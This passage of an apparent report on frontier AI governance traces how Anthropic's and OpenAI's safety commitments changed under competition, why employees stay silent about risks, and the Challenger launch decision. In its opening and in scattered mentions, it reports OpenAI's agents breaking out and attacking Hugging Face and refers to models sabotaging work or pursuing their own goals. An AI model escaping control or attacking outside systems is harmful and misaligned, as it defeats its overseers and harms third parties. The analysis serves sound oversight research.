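Publicity may not have caused even that. Within three weeks of the disclosure, Astra reached a level of hacking ability beyond any earlier OpenAI model, and the framework would have required OpenAI to restrict it even without publicity. The cause of the two-week pause is less clear, because OpenAI cited both the attack and Astra. Even if nobody outside had noticed the attack, it might have frightened the company's leaders into pausing, since it showed them that their agents could break out.

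The date when OpenAI's leaders ordered the pause would be better evidence of whether the finding or publicity prompted it than the dates of the company's announcements. An order on 20 July, while they were still working out what their agents had done, would suggest that the finding itself was decisive, while an order given after customers, officials and journalists had started asking questions would suggest that publicity mattered more. OpenAI has said that the pause came after the incident and lasted two weeks, but its announcements of 18 August and 1 September don't give the day it began.

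## What happens to written safety commitments under competition?

A rule set in advance, such as the one that led OpenAI to restrict Astra, helps testers only while it stays in force. Frontier developers write these rules themselves and can rewrite them when one becomes expensive or a rival gets ahead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. If its models outgrew its safeguards, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances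 so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic had already refused to treat its own models as less risky because other companies' language models were just as dangerous, since doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed itself to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments.

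Anthropic widened this exception in the second version of the policy, released in October 2024. Under the wording in force in May 2025, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the total risk would then be small, a comparison with rivals that it had refused to make in 2023. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception also appeared in a footnote, and Williams and Freund wrote that many people still thought the promise to pause was binding, an impression Anthropic failed to correct.

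Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains the general promise. It has two narrower commitments to delay, which apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

| Situation | What version 3.0 requires |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has no highly capable model and will not have one soon | No delay |
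| Anthropic has one, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's protection is at least as good as theirs |
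| At least one of those competitors has weak safeguards | No delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are | No delay, though Anthropic must use its best judgement |

A single careless competitor therefore releases Anthropic from any duty to delay, however careful the others are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which case applies, so the last situation may be the most common. Under the previous version, the company had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Now Anthropic is free to continue when it is unsure about its competitors.

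Anthropic still makes some promises regardless of what others do. It will keep its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it defends a decision largely by pointing to the risks competitors already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, must approve the report. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

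### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot make AI safe alone. If a careful developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet. It dropped the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it if that meant losing its lead.

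In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also reported that the old version's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

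Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act too. Instead, it wrote, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

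Critics can point to the timing of version 3.0. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. It said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it liked. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the far higher one for highly capable models. But Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did at least some of the work the old rule would have required.

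Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it. They thought Anthropic could otherwise have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception in the footnote. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it added little to the risk even when that wasn't true. They thought it was better to drop the promise and explain why, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

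They also reported Anthropic's point that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Any rule under which a company measures its own danger has this defect. But the defect supports letting outsiders do the measuring as much as it supports dropping those consequences, and version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

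Williams and Freund still objected that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubted that a report in which a company admitted to unacceptable risk but defended a launch would get the same attention. They also argued that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that if only collective action will work, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. In their view, it could at least have promised a minimum number of staff for the goals in its Roadmap.

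By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times without restoring the promise. An April revision, which Anthropic called a clarification, added that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances. Under the current text, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which does not commit it to doing so. A second April revision tightened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

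In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* addressed what counts as a highly capable model. Anthropic decided that AI tools could make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, if other obstacles kept the overall rate of progress steady. It wants the threshold to mark the point at which runaway progress begins. But both commitments to delay depend on this threshold, so on this interpretation they would take effect later or not at all.

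### OpenAI's computing power and its adjustment clause

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because OpenAI was still buying chips. If its total computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the new total.

OpenAI also set no yearly schedule. Fortune reported in May 2024 that people were unsure whether the team would get equal amounts each year or most of the total near the end. The team therefore couldn't point to a month in which OpenAI had clearly broken its word. But Fortune's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20 per cent, and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team that same month, less than a year into the four-year period. Unlike Anthropic, which announced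 the change to its policy, OpenAI does not seem to have announced that it was changing its promise.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an exception much like Anthropic's footnote. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce that it is relaxing them. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

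These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, but the last one only slows a decline in safeguards. If a third company released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to a level somewhat above that. A competitor with a similar clause could then cite both companies to justify lowering its safeguards too, and both it and OpenAI could truthfully claim to be more careful than the third company.

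OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the measures it took that month were stricter than before. But the clause concerns pressure from a reckless rival, and OpenAI's response to its own accident is weak evidence of how it would respond to that pressure.

### Anthropic's data-retention rule

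Zarkesh's other example of safety giving way to competition is about customers' data. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it required business customers to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. It wanted the records to help detect new kinds of cyberattack, and said it would not train its AI on them. Anthropic admitted in a report at the time that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also foresaw "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

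According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, customers objected to the policy even though Anthropic had exempted the latest version of its Opus model. OpenAI then offered them an alternative, announced on 19 August, that looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

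News of Anthropic's change of plan came out the next day. CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* reported, citing a source, that the company had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce. If so, OpenAI's announcement didn't start the change, though it may have sped it up. Anthropic confirmed the new policy in September, less than three months after the rule began, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

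Anthropic released an early version of the replacement in November. Customers must still keep 30 days of records, but they can store them on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the records for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot read the conversations.

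Zarkesh called this a reversal, which is only partly right. According to Anthropic's help page *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, Anthropic still requires 30-day data retention by default for models such as Fable 5.1, and a business needs Anthropic's express permission to use them without it. Anthropic did give up direct access to the evidence, and that loss would matter most if the customer were the attacker.

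The new arrangement is also close to what Anthropic promised in 2023. The first version of its policy required 30 days of records for more dangerous models, and allowed customers to keep them "in their cloud account". By May 2025 the company had changed this to a vaguer reference to any logs it needed. The June 2026 rule was therefore stricter than the original promise. Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 is harder to defend, because it let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retaining any of their data before the replacement was ready.

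### Two readings of the same record

A critic can argue that a company that drops a promise when it becomes hard to keep never put the value behind it into practice. On this view, Anthropic gained trust and recruits from its commitment to pause for more than two years, then withdrew it when a pause became conceivable. A defender can answer that pausing was only ever a means of making AI safer, and that a unilateral pause fails at this if it lets less careful companies take the lead. In that case, the honest course is to revise the rule openly. OpenAI instead left its promise of computing power unchanged and didn't keep it.

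If the critic is right, a company should tend to loosen its rules shortly before they apply and replace them with measures that put little burden on it. The change of February 2026 fits this pattern, and there are smaller examples. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats its security had to withstand. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the deadline to six months. It gave technical reasons both times, saying, for instance, that the longer interval was meant to prevent rushed tests. The three-day delay was also trivial.

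The defender's account implies that a company will keep taking precautions that don't make it lose its lead, and will try to get rules that bind everyone. There is evidence for this as well. Anthropic adopted its stronger protections even when it was unsure that its models required them, and it made a sacrifice by delaying a training run in 2026. In his December essay, Amodei asked for legislation setting a minimum standard for all developers, and opposed weakening their legal liability for harm.

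But according to thezvi, Amodei still considers a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The blogger asked him whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party. He should want one if competition is the only obstacle. The blogger also noted that a newer commitment, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, had already shrunk in practice because companies want to protect their intellectual property. That reason has little to do with a pause handing the lead to someone less careful, so it fits the critic's account better.

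Under both readings, Anthropic would drop the promise to pause, so the change doesn't show which is right. The company's budgets and contracts from 2023 to 2026 would be better evidence. Anthropic had promised to plan its finances for a pause, and if it kept reserves for one and warned investors and customers that one might come, it was acting on the promise while it lasted. Drafts of version 3.0 would also help by showing whether anyone estimated how much danger a pause would add or remove, or whether the discussion was mainly about revenue.

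If Anthropic develops a highly capable model well before anyone else, its policy commits it to delay until it can show that the risk is contained. Delaying in that situation would be strong evidence for the defender. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether a competitor is close, and Zarkesh's argument that it has a motive to think badly of its rivals applies here too.

### What employees can appeal to

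Under the old policy, an engineer who believed a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards could quote the sentence that required Anthropic to restrict it, and could report the breach anonymously. The reporting process has since improved. Staff can choose who receives a report, the board gets quarterly updates, and since early 2026 employees have been able to ask informally whether something breaks the rules.

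But a report of non-compliance has to identify a broken rule. If the chief executive decides that a model's benefits justify its risks, and the Risk Report explains why, the launch may not break any rules. The engineer can complain that the Risk Report left out evidence, but to argue that the company should have stopped, she has to persuade people rather than point to a broken rule.

Checking the report has also become harder for most employees. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show the unredacted text to all employees with regular clearance, and it argued that they could object if the public version was misleading. Since July 2026, it has promised the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely, but acknowledged that this information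 could be material to its risk assessment.

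## Why do employees keep quiet, and why are those who speak often not heard?

An engineer who can't point to a broken rule can still try to persuade someone, but first she has to decide that speaking up is worth it. Many people in ordinary companies decide it isn't. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance, advertising and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up in their current jobs.

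The interviewees were part-time MBA students who volunteered after hearing that the study was about speaking to superiors, so people with a relevant experience to describe were probably more likely to take part. The 34-in-40 figure is therefore a poor guide to how common silence is. The interviews are better evidence of what people hold back and why.

### What people hold back

Fifteen of the 40 interviewees had kept quiet about a colleague or boss who they thought was doing the job badly, and 14 about faults in how the organisation worked. Nine had not voiced their disagreement with a policy or decision, and eight had said nothing about a question of ethics or fairness. Some could speak only about certain subjects, and most of these felt free to discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems with the organisation. A man at a non-profit told Milliken and colleagues that he and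 his co-workers usually kept quiet in front of project directors about "holes in the research process".

Employees often keep quiet as a group. Of the 34 who had held something back, 26 thought their colleagues knew about the problem and were just as uneasy about raising it. Morrison and Milliken had proposed an explanation in a 2000 theoretical paper on what they called organisational silence. As Milliken and colleagues summarise it, employees swap stories and watch what happens to others, and so come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

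One woman in financial services learned this way. She knew that a colleague had raised an issue with the boss, who answered, "you got what you deserved". She concluded that speaking up would get her nowhere and only make her look bad, so she never tried. A single harsh reply can silence people who weren't in the room. Because they never test their belief that speaking up will go badly, they can still hold it after that manager has left.

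Managers notice the problem too. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

### Fear and futility

Employees may stay silent because they fear the consequences of speaking up, or because they think it will change nothing, which researchers call futility. Both reasons came up in the interviews, and many interviewees gave more than one reason.

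| Expected result of speaking up | Interviewees who mentioned it (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 11 |
| It would make no difference | 10 |
| They would lose a job or promotion, or suffer some other punishment | 9 |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 8 |

At least 12 people feared that speaking up would have bad consequences for them, and the number could be as high as 32 if nobody mentioned more than one such consequence. Ten said that speaking up would be futile. Fear was the more common reason in this small group, though perhaps by very little. But "fear" is a strong word here, since more people worried about their reputation and working relationships than about punishment.

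Elizabeth Morrison later studied the question again with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, using a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that feeling powerless played a key part in employees' silence. This doesn't settle whether fear or futility matters more, because a person without power can't protect herself from an angry boss or change the boss's decision.

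The two reasons also interact. Suppose an engineer thinks that preventing a bad launch would be worth 100 points, and that she would lose 2 points of goodwill by objecting. If she thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, objecting is worth 5 points on average, so she speaks. If she thinks her chance is only half a per cent, it is worth half a point, and she keeps quiet. She would still keep quiet if her company halved the loss of goodwill, so reassurance mainly helps people who think they might be heard.

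Few people carefully calculate the risk of speaking up. Milliken and colleagues pointed out that frightened people more easily recall reasons to be afraid, and so tend to exaggerate the danger. An employee may judge the risk more by one vivid story than by how her manager usually behaves.

### Unspoken rules

Employees sometimes keep quiet even when they face no threat and have not lost hope. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) reported four studies of beliefs about speaking up that people hold without examining them. The first used interviews at a large corporation, and the second used a survey to see whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere. They found that silence sometimes feels more like good manners than fear. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they wrote that speaking up "seems risky because it seems wrong or out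 of place".

Researchers have identified five beliefs that discourage employees from speaking up, which Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* lists with examples. Employees assume that whoever helped create a process will take offence at suggestions for changing it. They think they need solid data or a solution before they mention a problem. They believe they shouldn't raise problems with their boss in front of more senior people, or embarrass the boss in front of the group by not giving a private warning first. They also expect that speaking up will harm their careers.

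The belief that employees need solid data before speaking up could do the most harm in safety work, because early warnings are seldom solid. The engineer in the invented launch story waited for a rerun before telling anyone, and OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off. Waiting for proof avoids many false alarms, but the proof may come only after the launch.

A team can be quiet even if its manager has never punished anyone for speaking up, because employees may have learned to keep quiet in earlier jobs or from people higher up. Detert and Treviño (2010) interviewed 89 people in four units of a large high-tech company. They chose the units as matched pairs with high and low scores on the company's own survey about speaking up. When people explained why they did or didn't feel able to speak, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their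 immediate boss, according to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*. A sympathetic head of safety may therefore be unable to reassure staff who are worried about the chief executive.

### Why a low count can be a bad sign

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson set out to show that well-led hospital teams make fewer drug errors, but she found that the better-led teams had more detected errors. Her 1996 paper, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight units at two hospitals. Investigators spent six months looking for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports, and Edmondson surveyed the staff about their leaders and colleagues (159 of 289 replied). The units had between 2.3 and 23.7 detected errors, including near misses, per thousand patient days.

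She suspected that the well-led units were reporting more errors rather than making more. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units, who said after a mistake, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

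Suppose the nurses on one ward make 20 errors in a month and report 15 of them, while those on another make 30 and report 6. The second ward is more dangerous, but its official count is less than half as high. If the hospital praised wards for low counts, it would reward the wrong one and teach both to report less, leaving managers least informed about the wards that needed their help.

Edmondson could check this explanation by comparing two kinds of errors. Errors known only because staff volunteered them correlated strongly with how well the nurse manager coached the team (0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match). For errors that also turned up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31. This difference would be expected if good managers mainly affected reporting.

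But the study covered only eight units, so a correlation of 0.74, typical of the main results, is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about 0.95, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate how many errors people made from how many were detected. The study is good evidence that a low error count can mislead, but it doesn't show that open teams are safer.

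Edmondson's next study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), measured the belief directly. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking", such as admitting an error or asking for help. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, asking whether they agreed with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". She also asked managers outside each team to rate its work.

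Teams with more psychological safety did more "learning behaviour", such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and they performed better. The statistics were consistent with psychological safety improving performance by making learning easier. A team's confidence in its own ability had no separate link with learning when the analysis accounted for psychological safety.

Edmondson's outside raters also show how much self-report can inflate a result. When team members rated both their psychological safety and their learning, the correlation was 0.80, which would mean that differences in psychological safety are associated with 64 per cent of the variation in learning. When outsiders rated the learning, the correlation fell to 0.60, or 36 per cent of the variation. People who like their team probably rate everything about it generously. Psychological safety also had a correlation of 0.47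 with outsiders' ratings of performance. The relationship therefore holds with outside ratings, but Edmondson took all her measurements over a short period, so teams may have felt safer because they were doing well.

### When people speak and the danger remains

Researchers use "safety voice" to mean raising a concern about danger, and "safety listening" to mean how those who hear the concern respond. Most earlier studies of the two used questionnaires, imagined situations and simulators, in which nobody's life is at risk. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) uses transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which 11,001 people died. It analyses 14,128 turns of conversation between captains, first officers and flight engineers.

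Trained assistants read each turn and marked it as safety voice if the speaker raised a potentially dangerous situation or expressed concern. Routine checklists didn't count. The assistants then scored how others responded in the next three turns: −1 if they disagreed or reacted negatively, 0 if they ignored the concern, 1 if they agreed aloud and 2 if they acted immediately.

Crew members raised a concern in 170 of the 172 accidents, and on average about one speaking turn in seven expressed a concern. If silence were the usual cause of crashes, many of these transcripts should have contained no warning.

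The flight engineer on Kalitta flight 808 warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed, but the rest of the crew were looking for a light that marked the runway. Nobody had told him to be quiet or disputed what he said. The captain asked, "Where's the strobe?", and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Before USAF flight 27 crashed, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain repeated the remark, but the crew acted too late and 24 people died. Under this coding, a captain who acknowledges a concern gets a favourable score even if the aircraft keeps flying towards the danger.

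Noort and colleagues wrote that crews often ignored or rejected concerns, but the average response scored 0.89, close to spoken agreement. The assistants found only effective listening in 82 accidents and repeated poor listening in 33. Some crews listened well but had too little time or a fault they couldn't repair. Warnings can therefore fail because of poor listening, but in this sample they usually failed for other reasons.

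Crews whose members got worse responses raised fewer concerns, but the difference in responses accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. The researchers compared averages for whole transcripts, so they couldn't show that silence followed dismissive replies. They also reported that junior crew got worse responses than captains. They describe this difference as highly significant, but the test result they print would normally mean that chance could easily produce it, so it needs checking.

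They had firmer evidence that rank affects who speaks. Using a standard index of how far people in a country accept unequal power, they found that junior crew raised fewer concerns at airlines from more hierarchical countries. A rise of 50 points on the index, about half the scale, reduced the odds of junior crew raising a concern by roughly a third. Captains at those airlines raised more concerns. However, the index describes the airline's country, and some of the pilots may have come from elsewhere.

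The sample contains only accidents, so it can show that speaking up isn't always enough, but not how often it works. If co-pilots' warnings prevented 99 crashes out of 100, the sample would include only the one flight where the warning failed. The coding has limits too, because the researchers checked how well the assistants agreed about safety voice on just two transcripts, where agreement was good, and they report no such check for the listening scores.

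In a later analysis of the responses, *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) argued that whether listeners engage with a concern is a better guide to safety than their attitude to it, because engagement helps a team build an accurate picture of a growing danger. They later developed a tool for coding how people respond to safety concerns in real conversations. LSE, the London university where they did the work, says other industries can use it too. An AI company could apply it to messages about a worrying test result to see whether anyone asked a question or changed a plan.

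### Leaders who do what they say

Employees also learn whether to speak by comparing what their leaders say with what they do. Tony Simons, a management researcher, proposed the term "behavioural integrity" in a 2002 paper for the extent to which people think a manager's words and actions match. A manager who keeps every promise can therefore still score badly if nobody sees her do it. Behavioural integrity doesn't depend on whether the manager's values are good, so a boss who says speed comes first and acts accordingly has it too.

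Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, applied the idea to 54 nursing teams. A head nurse who wants patients to be safe asks her staff to follow the rules and to tell her when they have broken them, but these two requests can conflict. The researchers examined whether a head nurse whose actions match what she says about safety can get both.

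In teams where nurses thought the head nurse's actions matched her words, they gave safety a higher priority and felt more psychological safety. Giving safety a higher priority was associated with fewer reported treatment errors, while feeling more psychological safety was associated with more. A good leader could therefore both lower and raise the number of reports, so the total alone would not show how well she was doing.

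Teams that gave safety priority tended to report fewer errors, and this link was stronger in teams with more psychological safety. That makes sense if the number of reported errors tracks the number of actual errors only where people are willing to report them. Where nurses are afraid to report errors, the count may be low whether or not they are careful.

Nurses returned their questionnaires in sealed boxes or envelopes, and the researchers examined reported errors six months later, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*. The delay makes it less likely that a recent error had lowered the nurses' opinion of their boss. It doesn't rule out other causes. Good staffing, for example, could make it easier both to lead well and to avoid mistakes.

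*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013; final version 2015) examined the values that America's largest listed companies advertise. In a 2014 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the three economists reported that 85 per cent of S&P 500 companies had a section of their website about corporate culture. Eighty per cent advertised innovation, and 70 per cent integrity and respect. How often or how prominently a company advertised these values had no significant relationship with its performance. The economists suggested that claiming a value is so easy that everybody does it.

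Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales then used surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies performed better when employees thought that top managers were trustworthy and ethical. Listed companies were also less able to sustain integrity, which is relevant to AI companies preparing to sell shares. But Klein (2013) noted in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture* that the study compared companies at a single point in time, so success may have caused the trust. The three researchers tried to allow for the fact that employees tend to think well of their bosses when a company is thriving, but this is hard to do with one set of surveys.

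In 2020, Donald Sull and colleagues compared stated and perceived values more directly, by checking large companies' official values against what employees wrote about them in Glassdoor reviews. They found no meaningful correlation. People who post reviews are not a random sample of staff, and a company may publish a value because it knows it falls short. Even so, the result suggests that published values are not a useful guide to life inside a company. Neither group of researchers was studying safety, so an AI company's statement about safety might be more informative than most, especially if the company has tied it to specific rules.

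### What this implies for frontier developers

None of these researchers studied a frontier AI developer, where many employees are highly paid, believe in the company's mission and own shares that may be worth more than their salaries. Applying the results to these companies is therefore an inference. Most of the evidence is also correlational, so it is more useful for predicting where employees are likely to keep quiet than for working out how to change that.

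High pay probably doesn't make employees much less afraid to speak up. In the interviews, people worried less about punishment than about becoming known as a troublemaker or losing their colleagues' goodwill, and a large salary protects against neither. Owning shares may add to the fear, because a tester who asks for a delay before a stock market listing is asking her colleagues to risk their own money. If so, ending the threat to vested equity, as OpenAI did in 2024, would remove only part of the fear.

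The mission could encourage employees to speak up or discourage them. Pilots almost always spoke up when their own lives were at stake, and employees who think AI could kill everyone have a comparable reason to do so. But Edmondson warned that psychological safety is different from closeness, because members of a close-knit group can be reluctant to disagree. If people at Anthropic think any slowdown helps a worse competitor, as Zarkesh described, a colleague who asks for a delay risks looking disloyal to the mission.

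We would therefore expect staff to talk freely about the dangers of AI in general and to report an odd test result, but to hesitate before telling an executive that a particular launch plan is unsafe. More than a thousand people signed Pacing the Frontier when their leaders had signed too, which fits this prediction. Hubinger's public statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence fits it less well, because he was criticising his own employer on the subject he works on.

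Futility is probably a bigger obstacle at these companies than it was for the MBA students. When a chief executive says publicly that he is worried about AI, employees have less reason to fear saying the same, but they may still doubt that it will change the schedule. Some employees have complained that their leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. Those leaders would score 1 on the cockpit researchers' scale for agreeing aloud, like the captain who repeated the remark about birds. Ali and colleagues interviewed ethics staff who had a similar experience with product teams that were friendly but didn't carry out their recommendations.

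If that happens often, we would expect people to raise fewer concerns over time, or to leave, even though nobody punishes them. A woman at an internet consulting firm told Milliken and colleagues that everybody had known about a problem, but "a lot of people quit. They didn't think it would make a difference." AI researchers can find another job more easily than most people, so their companies may lose the employees who are most willing to object. But 267 people signed Pacing the Frontier anonymously, which is a reason to doubt that futility has replaced fear. If they had thought signing was pointless, they could have declined.

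The nursing study suggests that when leaders visibly give something up for safety, their staff should become both more careful and more willing to report problems. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 and Anthropic's delayed training run are opportunities to check this, but the number of internal reports could rise or fall. Executives would be wrong to assume from a rise in the following months that their models or staff had become less safe. A fall might mean that there were fewer faults or that people had stopped mentioning them.

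A company could tell the two apart by looking for faults independently, as the investigators did in Edmondson's hospitals. Reviewers from outside each team could read a random sample of its test transcripts and compare what they found with what the team had reported. If they found many problems the team had never mentioned, they would still have to ask whether its members had missed them or kept quiet about them.

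## How did other hazardous industries come to override their own engineers' warnings?

After a disaster, investigators can question everyone who handled a warning, as well as executives who never heard of it. Public inquiries did this after the loss of two space shuttles, an oil refinery explosion and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They published testimony and internal emails that are far more detailed than anything an AI company has released about its own decisions. But these inquiries cover only disasters, so they can't show how often managers reject a warning and turn out to be right.

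### The night before Challenger flew

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the launch site in Florida would be below freezing overnight. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time.

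That evening the engineers explained their concern to NASA managers by telephone. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

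According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's managers then attacked the evidence. Soot had got past the first O-ring on both boosters on the 53-degree flight, but this had also happened on a flight at 75°F (24°C). When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch if Thiokol objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a flight and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials later defended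 their response by saying the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

The earlier flights offered better evidence. All four launches with O-rings at 63°F or below had shown heat damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. But both sides had compared only the damaged flights, which hid the pattern.

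Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund and Kilminster, made the final decision to recommend launching.

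Lund told the Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the seals would fail.

When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy had not heard the argument at Thiokol because the line was on mute. About half an hour later, Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to tell him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but he did not mention the O-rings. He testified that the matter belonged at his level of management and had been resolved there.

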